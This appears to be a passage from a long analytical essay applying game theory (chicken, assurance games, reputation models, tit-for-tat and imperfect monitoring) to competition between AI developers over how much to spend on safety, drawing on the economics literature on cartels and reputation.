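A tough developer thus benefits most when the group would otherwise have more contributors than it needs. As the number that must hold back approaches the size of the group, the developer needs increasingly careful rivals for its toughness to work. If a single reckless developer can cause the disaster, everyone must hold back, and toughness never encourages restraint.

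These figures are illustrations, not Ward's, but his conditions have the same structure. He gives each player its own costs and benefits, so one may be willing to hold back when another is not. When one contribution from three players is enough, he multiplies the probabilities that each of the other two refuses and compares the product with a ratio of costs to benefits. If either rival is more likely to refuse, the remaining player is more likely to cooperate, as in the first row of the three-player table. His warning concerns groups that need more than one contribution.

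### How a record of toughness accumulates

In Ward's repeated game, each refusal raises the probability that others assign to another refusal, but by less each time. A simple rule with this property sets the probability that a rival presses on at (*m* + 1)/(*t* + 2), where *m* is the number of times it has done so in *t* rounds. The probability starts at 1/2 for a new rival and rises to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 if the rival presses on in each of the first three rounds.

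Suppose developers 2 and 3 both press on in every round, each hoping to make developer 1 hold back, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 4 as before. If one developer holding back is enough, developer 1 expects a benefit of only 2.5 in the first round and presses on. The expected benefit rises to 4.4 in the second round, and from then on developer 1 holds back and protects everyone. If two must hold back, developer 1 learns the same thing about its rivals, but its expected benefit falls from 5 in the first round to 4.4 in the second and 3.75 in the third. It holds back in the first two rounds, losing 4 each time and preventing nothing, and gives up in the third.

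A developer may also enter the race with a reputation. Ward notes that in his example, a player who starts with a higher reputation for toughness from other games does worse. A company known for refusing to compromise in an earlier market might therefore start the race with rivals already less willing to share the cost of safety, although the same reputation might have helped it against a single competitor.

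### When contributions vary in size

Safety spending is rarely all or nothing, and Ward also considers players who choose how much to contribute. In this case, the reversal can happen with only two players. Each player's beliefs about what the other will contribute follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which shifts with the other's past behaviour. A tough player is one from whom others expect little. With more than two players, the distribution describes the others' total contribution, and each player's record affects it in the same way.

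Suppose a developer spends *s* on safety and believes its rival's spending is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their combined spending must reach a threshold *T*. The probability that it does is Φ((*s* + μ − *T*)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so the developer chooses *s* to maximize *b*Φ((*s* + μ − *T*)/σ) − *s*. With *b* = 8, *T* = 10 and σ = 1, its best choices are as follows.

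| Expected spending by the rival | Best own spending | Chance of reaching the threshold | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 94% | 5.0 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 94% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 94% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | almost 0% | almost 0 |

At first, toughness works because the developer adds one unit for every unit it expects the rival to withhold, so the risk stays the same. But somewhere between an expected rival contribution of 5 and one of 4, filling the gap starts to cost the developer more than the good is worth, and its spending falls from more than 7 to nothing. A rival that had seen only the outcomes in the first three rows would conclude that it could safely be a little tougher.

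Greater uncertainty makes the developer give up at a higher level of expected rival spending. When σ is 1, it gives up if it expects its rival to spend less than about 4.03. When σ is 2, that threshold rises to about 5.35. A developer whose safety spending nobody can verify may therefore lead its rivals to give up while it is still spending a fair amount.

Ward shows that the argument also holds without a sharp threshold, provided the amount of the good rises with total contributions along a roughly S-shaped curve. Extra spending then has little effect when the total is low, the most effect in the middle, and less again near the top. A tough rival can leave the others at the bottom of the curve, where one more unit barely helps. The bell curve is a simplification because it allows negative contributions, but Ward considers this a minor problem if the range of contributions is small.

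The conclusion would change if the first unit of safety work helped the most and each later unit helped less. The less a rival spent, the more a developer's own spending would achieve, so toughness would encourage restraint at every level. Which pattern fits AI safety is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by hazard. Basic checks on a widely available model might bring large early gains, while a security programme that leaves attackers one way in might achieve little until it is nearly complete.

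Withholding may also fail to draw more from others because people dislike unequal sacrifice. In an experiment on voluntary giving, Kurzban and colleagues (2001) found that most players were willing to contribute at or slightly above the level of the lowest contributor in their group. The researchers attribute this partly to that dislike, so the finding does not confirm the calculation about thresholds. But if developers feel the same way, a tough rival would lower their spending even where an extra unit would still do some good.

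### What the reversal depends on

One premise is that a contribution is at least partly lost when the group fails. Suppose a developer that held back recovers a fraction *f* of its contribution if the accident happens anyway. In the case where two of three must hold back, a higher *p*₂ discourages developer 1 only if 1 − 2*p*₃ + *f p*₃² is negative. With no refund, this happens when *p*₃ exceeds 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.59 with a 50% refund and 0.76 with a 90% refund, and with a full refund toughness never discourages anyone. This agrees with Ward's remark that his analysis holds as long as part of the contribution cannot be returned. In a safety race that part is probably large, because a developer cannot recover the salaries and computing time it spent on testing, or the months its product was late.

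Taylor's version of the pivotality argument in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, which draws on his work with Ward, assumes that costs and benefits do not change with the size of the group. He considers this reasonable in many cases but not all. A race may be an exception, because a developer that holds back loses more customers when its rivals press on. Take the case most favourable to toughness, where one developer holding back is enough to prevent the accident, and suppose *b* is 10 and *p*₃ is 0.5. If holding back always costs 4, developer 1 gives way once *p*₂ exceeds 0.8. If it costs 3 when developer 2 holds back and 5 when developer 2 presses on, developer 1 never gains by giving way, however tough developer 2 looks. Competition for customers can therefore undermine toughness even in this case.

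The calculations also treat the other developers' choices as independent. If developer 3 copied developer 2, developer 1 would never be pivotal in the middle case, because the other two would either both hold back, making its effort unnecessary, or both press on, making it useless. Ward observes that the standard accounts of commitment did not explain how one player's commitment affects the others' in a larger group. One commitment might set off a bandwagon of refusals, or make others withdraw their own commitments. A bandwagon would make toughness considerably more dangerous than the three-player table suggests.

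The most debatable premise in Ward's model is that each player estimates what the others will do and chooses the best reply, even though the estimates need not form an equilibrium. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, the middle case has an equilibrium in which each developer presses on with a probability of about 0.72. If developer 2's probability rises to 0.9, developers 1 and 3 can both remain indifferent only if each lowers its own probability to 0.625. Equilibrium reasoning therefore implies that toughness encourages restraint here. But for a developer that responded to its estimates, the expected benefit of holding back would fall to about 3.2, below *c*, and it would press on.

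Ward's assumption seems to better describe players who learn from each other's records. If everyone's estimates rise even slightly above 0.72, holding back becomes less worthwhile, so players press on more often and the estimates rise further. Players who learn this way would drift away from the equilibrium and end up all pressing on. But in another equilibrium, developer 2 always presses on and gets its 10, while the other two always hold back. To reach it, developers 1 and 3 must each be confident that the other will hold back, and they may gain that confidence if they can talk.

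### Agreeing on who must contribute

van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, tested the effect of talking on small groups playing for money. Each person could give a fixed amount towards a payment that the whole group would receive, but only if at least a specified number gave. Groups that could not communicate failed to find enough contributors 35% of the time. Slightly over half of the successful ones had more contributors than necessary, so only about three groups in ten got the number exactly right.

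Groups that could talk agreed on how many contributors they needed and named them. They always received the payment, with almost no waste. The experimenters call the people named a *minimal contributing set*. They suggest that it works because each member knows that the payment depends on every member of the set contributing. Contributing is then reasonable, although a member who expected another not to contribute would do better to keep the money. Members of these groups also reported less risk and less conflict over what people ought to do.

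Naming the set of developers who must hold back replaces a guess in the pivotality calculation with near certainty. If two of three developers must hold back and everyone knows which two, each of them expects to be pivotal. The third can be as tough as it likes without discouraging them, as long as they trust each other. The experiment shows that groups can solve this problem, but it does not test how toughness affects the solution. Ward notes that the experimenters did not see their game as chicken and gave nobody a chance to commit in advance to refusing.

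If people can commit to not contributing, each has a reason to do so before the group names its contributors, and if too many succeed, too few will remain to reach the minimum. Taylor mentions unpublished computer simulations by Ward whose early results suggested that this rush to commit could still level off with a subgroup of the right size. Van de Kragt and colleagues also expect larger groups to have more trouble with unreasonable members, which makes agreement harder, although they argue that groups can adapt.

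The number of actors may matter less than how they are divided into groups. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* reports an experiment in which people played chicken repeatedly and could signal before each round whether they intended to cooperate. They cooperated considerably less when two teams of two faced each other than when two individuals played or when four people played as a single group. The team game and the single-group game both had four players, so the split into teams probably reduced cooperation. This suggests that rivalry between countries could make coordination harder for AI developers even if the number of companies stayed the same.

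### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Players who cannot agree on a contributor may wait. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, study people who must decide when to make a fixed contribution to a public good, each hoping that another will contribute first. This is a war of attrition, and the delay hurts everyone who goes without the good in the meantime. Ward leaves timing out of his models but considers it important in practice.

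The delay can grow with the number of developers, because each is less inclined to pay when more others might. Suppose one developer must pay for a safety measure that would protect everyone, and the cost equals the harm that each developer suffers in four months without it. If all face this same cost, each must be indifferent between paying now and waiting. Waiting a month means suffering one month's harm, but it saves the equivalent of four if another developer pays, so each of the *n* developers pays at a rate of 1/(4(*n* − 1)) per month. The average delay is 4(*n* − 1)/*n* months, which is 2 months for two developers, 2.7 for three and 3.6 for ten.

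The result changes if costs differ and each developer knows only its own. A developer with a low cost gains less by waiting, so it gives in sooner. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12 months' worth of harm, the average delay is 12(*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* + 1)) months, which is 2 months for two or three developers and about 1 month for ten. Each developer waits longer in a larger group, but the group is more likely to include one with a low cost.

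A player looks tough in this contest by persuading others that its own cost is high. Some players can do this without a reputation. FAO describes a user of a shared resource who is too poor to survive a period of restraint, and who can therefore credibly refuse while a richer user bears the whole burden. A developer that would go bankrupt if it delayed a release might be in a similar position. Anyone who knew its finances would believe its refusal, but when rivals cannot see each other's finances, a wealthy developer has a reason to claim to be poor.

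This account of delay assumes that the good stays available for the same contribution and that a single contribution is enough. Ward points out that in many cases, especially environmental ones, the good deteriorates while players refuse to cooperate. They may eventually have to cooperate at once or lose it permanently, and even then may have to cooperate for a long time just to avoid disaster. A contest over toughness could thus turn a problem that one developer might have solved into one that needs several. After that, another refusal may discourage the others instead of pushing one of them to contribute.

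Players left in an assurance game need to find out whether the others would hold back if they did. In Ward's *Testing the Waters* (1989), players with assurance preferences do not know each other's preferences and learn about them by watching each other's moves. Holding back is the most efficient way for them to find out, and it may be worth the risk of a short-term loss. If a developer in this position repeatedly refused to hold back, it would do little except hide its willingness to cooperate from its rivals.

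## What a reputation for restraint is worth

In chicken, a reputation for restraint encourages rivals to press on rather than show restraint in return. If a rival is sure that a developer will hold back whatever happens, the rival's best reply is to press on and take 4, which leaves the developer with 2. The developer needs no reputation to get 2, because holding back never earns less than that.

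The table shows what a developer earns in each game from the earlier comparison when its rival is sure of the developer's type and plays its best response.

| Game | Known always to press on | Known always to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance | 1 | 3 |
| Harmony | 1.5 | 3 |

Unconditional restraint wins the rival's cooperation only in the assurance game. (In harmony, the rival would hold back anyway.) With the assurance payoffs, a rival that cares only about the current round holds back if it thinks the probability that the developer will hold back is above 1/2, so the argument about short-lived rivals and toughness applies here too. If such rivals initially think there is a 1% chance that the developer always holds back, at most six of them will press on against a developer that does. The developer gets 0 in those rounds and 3 afterwards,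 an average of at least 2.8 if δ is 0.99, compared with 1 if everyone presses on.

The two reputations differ again when the rival is long-lived and equally patient. *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games* (Thomas and Cripps, 1997) studies games in which one outcome is best for both players, as mutual restraint is in the assurance game. It shows that a player who might be committed to cooperating can still end up close to its minimax payoff, which is 1 in the assurance table.

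Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, explains how this can happen. In the bad equilibrium, the rival presses on for a long opening stretch, although it expects the developer to hold back in most rounds. It fears holding back in a round when the developer presses on, because the two would then settle permanently into a poor outcome. If the rival is very patient, even a small chance of this keeps it pressing on. The developer therefore presses on only rarely, so the rival learns slowly, and the stretch can use up most of the reputation's value. Pei notes that the result fails if players can renegotiate out of a punishment that hurts both, so it limits what theory can guarantee and is not a forecast.

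A reputation for toughness in chicken does not have this weakness if only one side's type is in doubt. In *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) prove that a player can then earn nearly its full commitment payoff even against an equally patient rival. A rival resists only if it expects a later reward, and in chicken there is little room for one, because whenever the developer's payoff is close to 4, the rival's is close to 2. In the assurance game, an outcome that is good for one is good for both, so a rival can resist for a long time in the hope of a later reward.

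### Restraint that depends on the rival

A player that holds back only as long as its rival seems to do the same gives the rival a reason to hold back, even in games where unconditional restraint would encourage the rival to press on. A simple form of this conditional restraint is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player holds back in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) used this rule to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for some time in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, even though cooperation should unravel from the end. The paper assumes that one player, here developer 1, is probably ordinary but might be a type that can only play tit-for-tat. Both developers see each other's past moves.

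A tit-for-tat player never presses on first and never ignores a breach, so if developer 1 does either, developer 2 knows that developer 1 is ordinary. Cooperation then unravels as usual, and both press on for a payoff of 1 each in every remaining round.

Developer 2 can test its rival at little risk by holding back until developer 1 first presses on, then pressing on in every later round. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that developer 1 plays tit-for-tat, and 100 rounds remain. Compared with both developers pressing on throughout, this plan earns 2 more points per round against a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 point in total against any other, for an expected gain of at least 19 points. An ordinary developer 1 that copies tit-for-tat answers each breach in the next round, so it ends up within 4 points of developer 2's total. Its gain from imitation therefore also grows with the number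 of rounds left, while pressing on first would bring it a one-time gain of at most 3 points.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the proof implies that an ordinary developer 1 is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 5/*q* + 2 rounds remain, where *q* is the probability developer 2 assigns to facing a tit-for-tat player. This threshold is 52 rounds if *q* is 10% and 502 if *q* is 1%, however long the race. In a race of 1,000 rounds with *q* at 10%, developer 1 therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 948. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for both developers than some other equilibrium, neither developer presses on before the last 53 rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that these limits are loose. In one case, their formula allows pressing on in the last ten rounds, when it should occur only in the last round.

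The imitation can work even if it fools no one. If developer 2 knows that developer 1 is ordinary, but developer 1 is unsure whether developer 2 knows, both will keep up the pretence because both profit from it. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted play well.

Doubt about a player's preferences does less to sustain cooperation than doubt about the rule it follows. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each see a small chance that the other prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained rival, as in an assurance game. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is pressing on in every round. Even if each player is certain that the other has these preferences, neither will hold back unless it expects the other to. A developer known to fear a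 catastrophe may therefore get less cooperation than one known to reciprocate.

### What carries over to chicken

Testing a rival is even less risky in chicken, because a developer that always holds back gets at least 2, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself. If its rival plays tit-for-tat with probability *q*, always holding back earns at least 2 + *q* per round.

The penalty for exposure, however, depends on the game being a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone knows that both developers will press on once developer 1 has revealed that it is ordinary. The last round of chicken has two lopsided equilibria, in each of which one developer presses on and the other holds back. If the exposed developer is the one that holds back, its payoff falls from 3 to 2, so it has a reason to protect its reputation. If it is the one that presses on, its payoff rises to 4 and it would welcome exposure.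 If rivals also think a tough type is possible, they may mistake a breach for toughness and give way.

As with the trigger threat, punishing is harder in chicken, because a punisher whose rival keeps pressing on would do better to give way. Tit-for-tat is also too mild for the chicken table. A rival can alternate between pressing on and holding back during one round of punishment, earning 4, 2, 4, 2 and so on. This averages 3 before discounting and slightly more after it, because the 4 comes first. Kreps and colleagues rule this out by assuming that players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than players who both cooperate, but in the chicken table they earn the same. Lipman (1986), in *Cooperation among egoists in Prisoners' Dilemma and Chicken games*, similarly finds that the main barrier to the evolution of cooperation in chicken is that mutual cooperation may not be the best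 outcome for the players as a group. With the payoffs used here, two rounds of punishment after each breach would deter a rival whose discount factor is at least 0.62.

### A reputation for punishing

*Reputation and Experimentation in Repeated Games With Two Long-Run Players* (Thomas and Evans, 1997) considers a player who may be committed to punishing its opponent for longer and longer periods. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes a version in which this player punishes the first breach for one round, the second for two, and so on, and offers to cooperate again after each punishment.

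In chicken, a rival that breaches at every opportunity gets 4 once per cycle and then at most 2 in each round of punishment. Its average over a cycle is at most 3 with one round of punishment, 2.5 with three and 2.2 with nine, while a rival that always holds back gets 3. The growing punishments also address the fear that undermined restraint in the assurance game. A rival may suspect that cooperating would bring an even worse response, but after enough punishments it has little to lose by trying.

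Thomas and Evans show that a developer can count on nearly the highest payoff that still leaves its rival its minimax payoff, provided the rival is patient and the developer is much more patient. The highest such payoff is 3 in the assurance game, 4 in chicken and about 3.67 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the developer could press on in two rounds out of three and demand that its rival always hold back. A reputation for punishing can therefore enforce exploitation as well as mutual restraint, depending on what the punisher demands.

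Kindness alone does not guarantee cooperation. In *Cooperation and Punishment*, Evans and Thomas (2000) study common-interest games between players who do not discount the future. For every cooperative type, they imagine a nasty double that behaves identically until its opponent departs from some uncooperative pattern, then punishes the opponent forever. If the opponent thinks the double is more likely, nothing it sees while following the pattern will persuade it to try cooperating. Cooperation is guaranteed only if the possible types include some that are prepared to punish almost all the time. A type that relents every tenth round to see whether its opponent will cooperate is not severe enough.

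These results may be hard to apply to a safety race. Rivals would have to find such a severe type plausible, and Mailath and Samuelson say that research on reputation needs a better account of which types are likely. Punishing a rival also means racing, so longer punishments would increase the danger that restraint was supposed to reduce. An accident might end the race before cooperation returned.

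If two equally patient developers both seek reputations, theory often cannot predict the outcome. *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games* (Chan, 2000) shows that a small doubt about both players' types leaves a wide range of outcomes possible. Finding out whether the other's good behaviour is genuine can take so long that the reputation brings no benefit. In the assurance table, a developer's average payoff could be anything from just above 1 to 3. Kreps and colleagues got a sharper prediction because a known last round determines what ordinary players do once exposed. Without a known last round, exposed players may still cooperate or fight, depending on what each expects. Chicken is an exception to Chan's result when only one player's type is in doubt. Cripps and colleagues conjecture that the players fight a war of attrition when both types are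 in doubt.

### Hard cases

A developer may hold back because it is behind, so a delay is weaker evidence of restraint when a rival cannot tell whether a model was finished. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer practises conditional restraint, and that an ordinary developer would hold back a finished model half the time. If the rival knows that the model was finished, a delay raises its estimate to 33%. If the rival thinks there was an 80% chance that the developer had nothing to release, a delay raises its estimate only to 22%.

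A developer that is behind may also be unable to press on after a breach. Its rival might then mistake it for one with unconditional restraint and, in a game of chicken, would have a strong reason to keep pressing on. The developer's restraint is much better evidence once it has caught up and has something to lose by waiting.

Another developer may hold back only while others are watching. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Liu in which customers see only whether a firm made an effort in the previous period. An ordinary firm slacks whenever customers can see that it just made an effort. Otherwise it makes an effort half the time, so overall it does so in only a third of periods. Customers still trust it after each effort, because they began with at least a 50% belief that the firm was honest and never see enough of its record to learn otherwise.

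In chicken, suppose a developer holds back in the 70% of rounds when rivals can watch it and presses on in the rest. A rival that always holds back averages 2.7, and the developer averages 3.3. The rival is worse off than under full restraint but better off than if it gave way to an openly tough developer, so it may tolerate cheating it suspects. Such a reputation may not last, though. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, find that when observation is noisy, a player cannot indefinitely keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if everyone knew its type.

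A change of leadership can make a company's record a less reliable guide to its future behaviour. Suppose there is a 5% chance each round that new leaders take over, half of new leaders are committed to restraint, and rivals cannot see the change. Then even a perfect record cannot make rivals more than 97.5% sure that the next round's leaders are committed. After a breach, the probability they assign to this falls to 2.5% rather than zero, because committed leaders may have just taken over. In an equilibrium that Mailath and Samuelson describe, four good rounds in a row then raise that probability to 7%, 16%, 33% and 66%.

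Turnover of this kind weakens the threat of permanent punishment, since one good round after a breach suggests the offenders may have left. It also weakens promises, which successors may not keep. But it gives committed leaders a reason to keep demonstrating restraint, because rivals always wonder whether something has changed. An AI company's rivals would notice a new chief executive and could reset their belief to 50%. They might not notice a change in how much risk the board will accept.

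### Knowing what the rival did

Unlike a developer that always presses on or always holds back, one that practises conditional restraint needs to know what its rival is doing. It cannot simply infer this from its own results, because a higher risk of an accident may stay invisible until the accident happens.

Suppose the developer discovers each breach with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After discovering one, it presses on permanently, and its rival's best reply is to hold back and take 2. A breach earns the rival 1 extra now but, with probability *d*, costs it 1 in every later round. The rival therefore holds back only if

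δ ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

The minimum discount factor is 1/2 if the developer discovers every breach, 2/3 if it discovers half of them, and 0.91 if it discovers one in ten. If it discovers none, no amount of patience is enough. The rival keeps racing in secret, and the developer, believing that both are holding back, gets a payoff of 2, the same as a developer that holds back unconditionally.

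## Building a reputation on investment nobody else can see

A developer that holds back only as long as its rival does may discover a breach late, or react to one that never happened. Both errors result from *imperfect monitoring*, in which players observe each other's actions only through noisy or delayed evidence. The payoff table for the game of chicken shows how much delay and noise there can be before players stop holding back.

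### Late discoveries and false alarms

Suppose the developer always discovers a breach, but only after *L* rounds, and then presses on permanently. The delay *L* is the *detection lag*. A rival that presses on in secret gets 4 for *L* rounds and 2 in every later round, a discounted average of 4 − 2δᴸ. Holding back earns it 3, so it holds back only if

δᴸ ≥ 1/2.

If δ is 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is 6 rounds. It is 13 rounds at 0.95 and 68 at 0.99. In other words, the developer must discover the breach before a future payoff loses half its value. With a new model every three months, 6 rounds is a year and a half, which seems long enough to notice that a rival has cut its safety team. But if each round has a 20% chance of being the last, the limit is 3 rounds, even for developers that are otherwise perfectly patient. (A disaster shared by all the developers changes the calculation again,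 as the next section explains.)

Now suppose a developer's safety spending is hidden. In each round, its rival sees only whether an alarm occurs, such as a hurried launch or a rumour of cancelled tests. The probability of an alarm is *x* if the developer holds back and *y* if it presses on. After the first alarm, the rival presses on permanently and the developer gets 2. The rival profits from this switch, so the alarm has to be something it cannot invent.

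Before any alarm, a developer that holds back gets 3, which is 1 more than it would get afterwards. Since a false alarm may come in any round, this advantage is worth a total of 1/(1 − δ(1 − *x*)). Pressing on for one round earns the developer 1 extra but raises its risk of losing the advantage by *y* − *x*. Holding back is therefore at least as good if

δ(*y* − *x*) ≥ 1 − δ(1 − *x*).

The table gives the results when δ is 0.9.

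| False alarms per round (*x*) | True detection needed (*y*) | Average payoff for holding back | Average rounds until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 3.00 | never |
| 5% | 21% | 2.69 | 20 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.53 | 10 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.36 | 5 |

Rearranging the condition gives *y* ≥ 2*x* + (1 − δ)/δ, so each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate requires two more in the true-detection rate. Even for an extremely patient developer, an alarm must be at least twice as likely after a breach as without one. False alarms make an alarm weaker evidence of a breach and shorten the cooperation that a careful developer is trying to protect.

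The requirement is higher if both developers hide their spending and an alarm does not show which of them pressed on. If both respond to an alarm by switching permanently to the equilibrium in which each presses on half the time and gets 2.5, the condition becomes *y* ≥ 3*x* + 2(1 − δ)/δ. With 5% false alarms and δ at 0.9, *y* must be at least 37%, compared with 21% when only one developer is under suspicion.

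Permanent punishment also wastes a lot of cooperation. In the case with one hidden investor, if *y* is 50% and *x* is 5%, four rounds of punishment after each alarm are enough to deter a breach. The developer's average payoff rises from 2.69 to 2.87, because punishment now takes up only about one round in six.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Temporary punishment of this kind comes from a model of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high, although each could profit by secretly selling more. The firms see the market price, but not each other's output or the random changes in demand that also move the price. They agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, every firm returns to its ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then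 all restrict output again.

In equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that the others are keeping to the agreement, so it can infer that a low price was caused by weak demand. The firms still respond to low prices by returning to competitive output, because without that punishment, restricting output at other times would no longer be worthwhile. No firm gains by refusing to take part, since producing competitively is its best reply when the others are doing so.

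In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, and each punishment is a ten-week price war. The cartel therefore restricts output for 40 weeks on average between wars, which means about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, which Green and Porter consider presumptive evidence that real firms have behaved this way. In this model, price wars keep the cartel going, although economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing.

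A burst of racing between AI developers might likewise be part of a working arrangement, but it would be much more dangerous than a price war. A price war costs firms some profit, while a few rounds of racing could cause the accident that everyone wanted to avoid. In a related result, Porter found that under the most profitable agreement, firms give up some profit in normal periods so that punishments can be rarer and shorter. Developers might also do better with a modest safety standard that nobody is much tempted to break than with a strict one that only long punishments could enforce.

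Green and Porter's model requires a stable industry in which firms choose only their output, so they cannot single out one suspect for punishment. It also requires an imperfect signal of conduct that every firm sees. AI developers have imperfect signals, but their industry changes quickly and each may have different information about the others. If one developer punishes a rival over a signal the rival never saw, the rival may mistake the punishment for a new breach and retaliate.

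### Building a reputation through noise

Noise also slows reputation building. When short-lived rivals see every action, a developer that always holds back in the assurance game meets at most six rivals that press on, even if rivals initially believe there is only a 1% chance that it is committed to restraint. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended their earlier reputation results to actions that opponents see only through noisy outcomes. They found that a sufficiently patient player can still expect about as much as it would get by publicly committing to its best strategy. The main condition is that a long enough record of outcomes would statistically distinguish the player's strategy from the alternatives.

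Suppose rivals see only a noisy audit report, which is favourable in 80% of rounds when the developer holds back and in 50% when it presses on. A rival presses on only if it thinks the probability that the developer will hold back is at most 1/2, so a rival that presses on expects a favourable report at most 65% of the time. If the developer always holds back, 80% of reports will be favourable on average, so such rivals will tend to see more favourable reports than they expected and revise their beliefs.

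Information theory limits how long rivals can remain doubtful. With a 1% initial belief, the total expected surprise over the race cannot exceed ln 100, or about 4.6. Each round with a doubtful rival uses up at least 0.054 of this on average, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 85, compared with 6 when rivals see actions directly. At a δ of 0.99, noise lowers the developer's guaranteed average payoff from 2.8 to about 1.3, barely more than the 1 it would get if everyone pressed on. The guarantee returns to about 2.8 only when δ reaches 0.999. The theorem still holds with noise, but it is useless to a developer that expects the race to last a few dozen rounds.

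This example assumes that everyone knows how reliable the audits are. Deb and Ishii (2024), in *Reputation Building under Uncertain Monitoring*, study a firm that knows how reliable its signals are while its customers do not. They give the example of environmental labels. There are more than 400, some with strict standards and others with none, and a customer who sees a label may not know which kind it is.

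The same could happen with safety audits. Suppose a strict auditor gives favourable reports to 80% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones, but a lax auditor gives them to 80% of careless developers. A record of 80% favourable reports then fits both a careful developer with a strict auditor and a careless one with a lax auditor, and a longer record will not distinguish them. Deb and Ishii show that, in some equilibria of such cases, even a very patient firm that might be committed to good behaviour earns much less than the commitment should bring.

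Deb and Ishii's remedy is for observers to consider it possible that the firm regularly takes actions that teach them how reliable the signals are, and otherwise takes the action for which it wants a reputation. An AI developer might, for example, submit a model with a known fault to show that its auditor would reject it. They find that a long demonstration at the start is generally not enough, and the firm must keep returning to it. A firm may also prefer to leave observers confused, because it can sometimes earn more that way than if they knew how to read the signals.

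### Why these reputations wear out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove that when an ordinary player passes for a committed one, observers eventually learn the truth from noisy evidence.

The main example fits a developer that serves a new client each round. If the client trusts it, the developer gets a payoff of 2 for being careful and 3 for being careless. If the client does not trust it, it gets 0 for being careful and 1 for being careless. Clients trust the developer if they think the probability that it will be careful is above 1/2. They see audit reports, but not how careful the developer is.

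The theorem has three conditions. Every report must be possible whatever the developer does, so that no single report proves what it did. A long record of reports must be enough to tell the developer's actions apart. The action the developer builds a reputation for must have only one best reply, and must be one that an ordinary developer would not choose against that reply. Being careful meets this last condition, because once clients trust the developer, it gets 3 by being careless and only 2 by being careful.

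Cripps and colleagues explain the result using equilibria in which play depends only on clients' current belief. In such an equilibrium, an ordinary developer cannot always be careful. If clients expected it to be, they would learn nothing about its type from the reports, so a bad report would do it no harm and it would have no reason to take care.

A developer is most tempted to cut corners when its reputation is strongest. With the audits described above, a bad report lowers clients' belief that the developer is committed from 50% to 29%, but from 99% only to 97.5%. A trusted developer can therefore cut a corner and lose almost none of its reputation, though many small lapses eventually reveal that it isn't committed. If clients saw its actions directly, even one lapse would expose it, and this threat could preserve the reputation indefinitely.

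This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result because the two theorems are about different stretches of time. If everybody knew that the developer was ordinary, its average payoff in this example could be at most 1.33, however patient it was. If clients see a small chance that it is committed to taking care, a sufficiently patient developer can expect an average payoff of nearly 2, measured from the start, because the early rounds weigh most heavily. Later, clients think commitment so unlikely that the guarantee would require more patience than the developer has. Clients who arrive late in the race therefore have less reason to trust an ordinary developer than those who arrived early.

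The theorem does not apply to every reputation in a safety race. The table shows whether the theorem's last condition holds in the games used so far, with each rival or client playing once.

| Reputation | Best reply | Ordinary developer's best action against that reply | Does the theorem rule out a lasting reputation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toughness in chicken | Hold back | Press on | No |
| Unconditional restraint in chicken | Press on | Hold back | No, but it earns only 2 |
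| Unconditional restraint in the prisoner's dilemma | Press on | Press on | Yes |
| Unconditional restraint in the assurance game | Hold back | Hold back | No |
| Care for trusting clients | Trust | Be careless | Yes |

In chicken, then, noise does not have to destroy a reputation for toughness, because an ordinary developer also wants to press on when its rival gives way. Cripps and colleagues extend the theorem to more complicated rules of behaviour and, under further conditions, to long-lived rivals. The theorem need not rule out a lasting reputation for conditional restraint if the rule is part of an equilibrium of the repeated game, since an ordinary developer would then follow the rule anyway. The punishment after an alarm in the earlier example can support such a rule if detection is good enough. Better monitoring thus allows a reputation for conditional restraint to last by giving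 ordinary developers a reason to hold back.

### Short records, replacement and news about motives

Reputations can also last if observers never finish learning a player's type. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists three ways that earlier models achieved this: competition between several long-lived players, types that change over time, and opponents with short memories. It adds a fourth, in which newcomers may replace players that do badly. Observers then may not see any one player long enough to learn its type. But a player that expects to be replaced also cares less about the future, so it has less reason to protect its reputation. Losing a licence or a major government contract could affect an AI developer in both ways.

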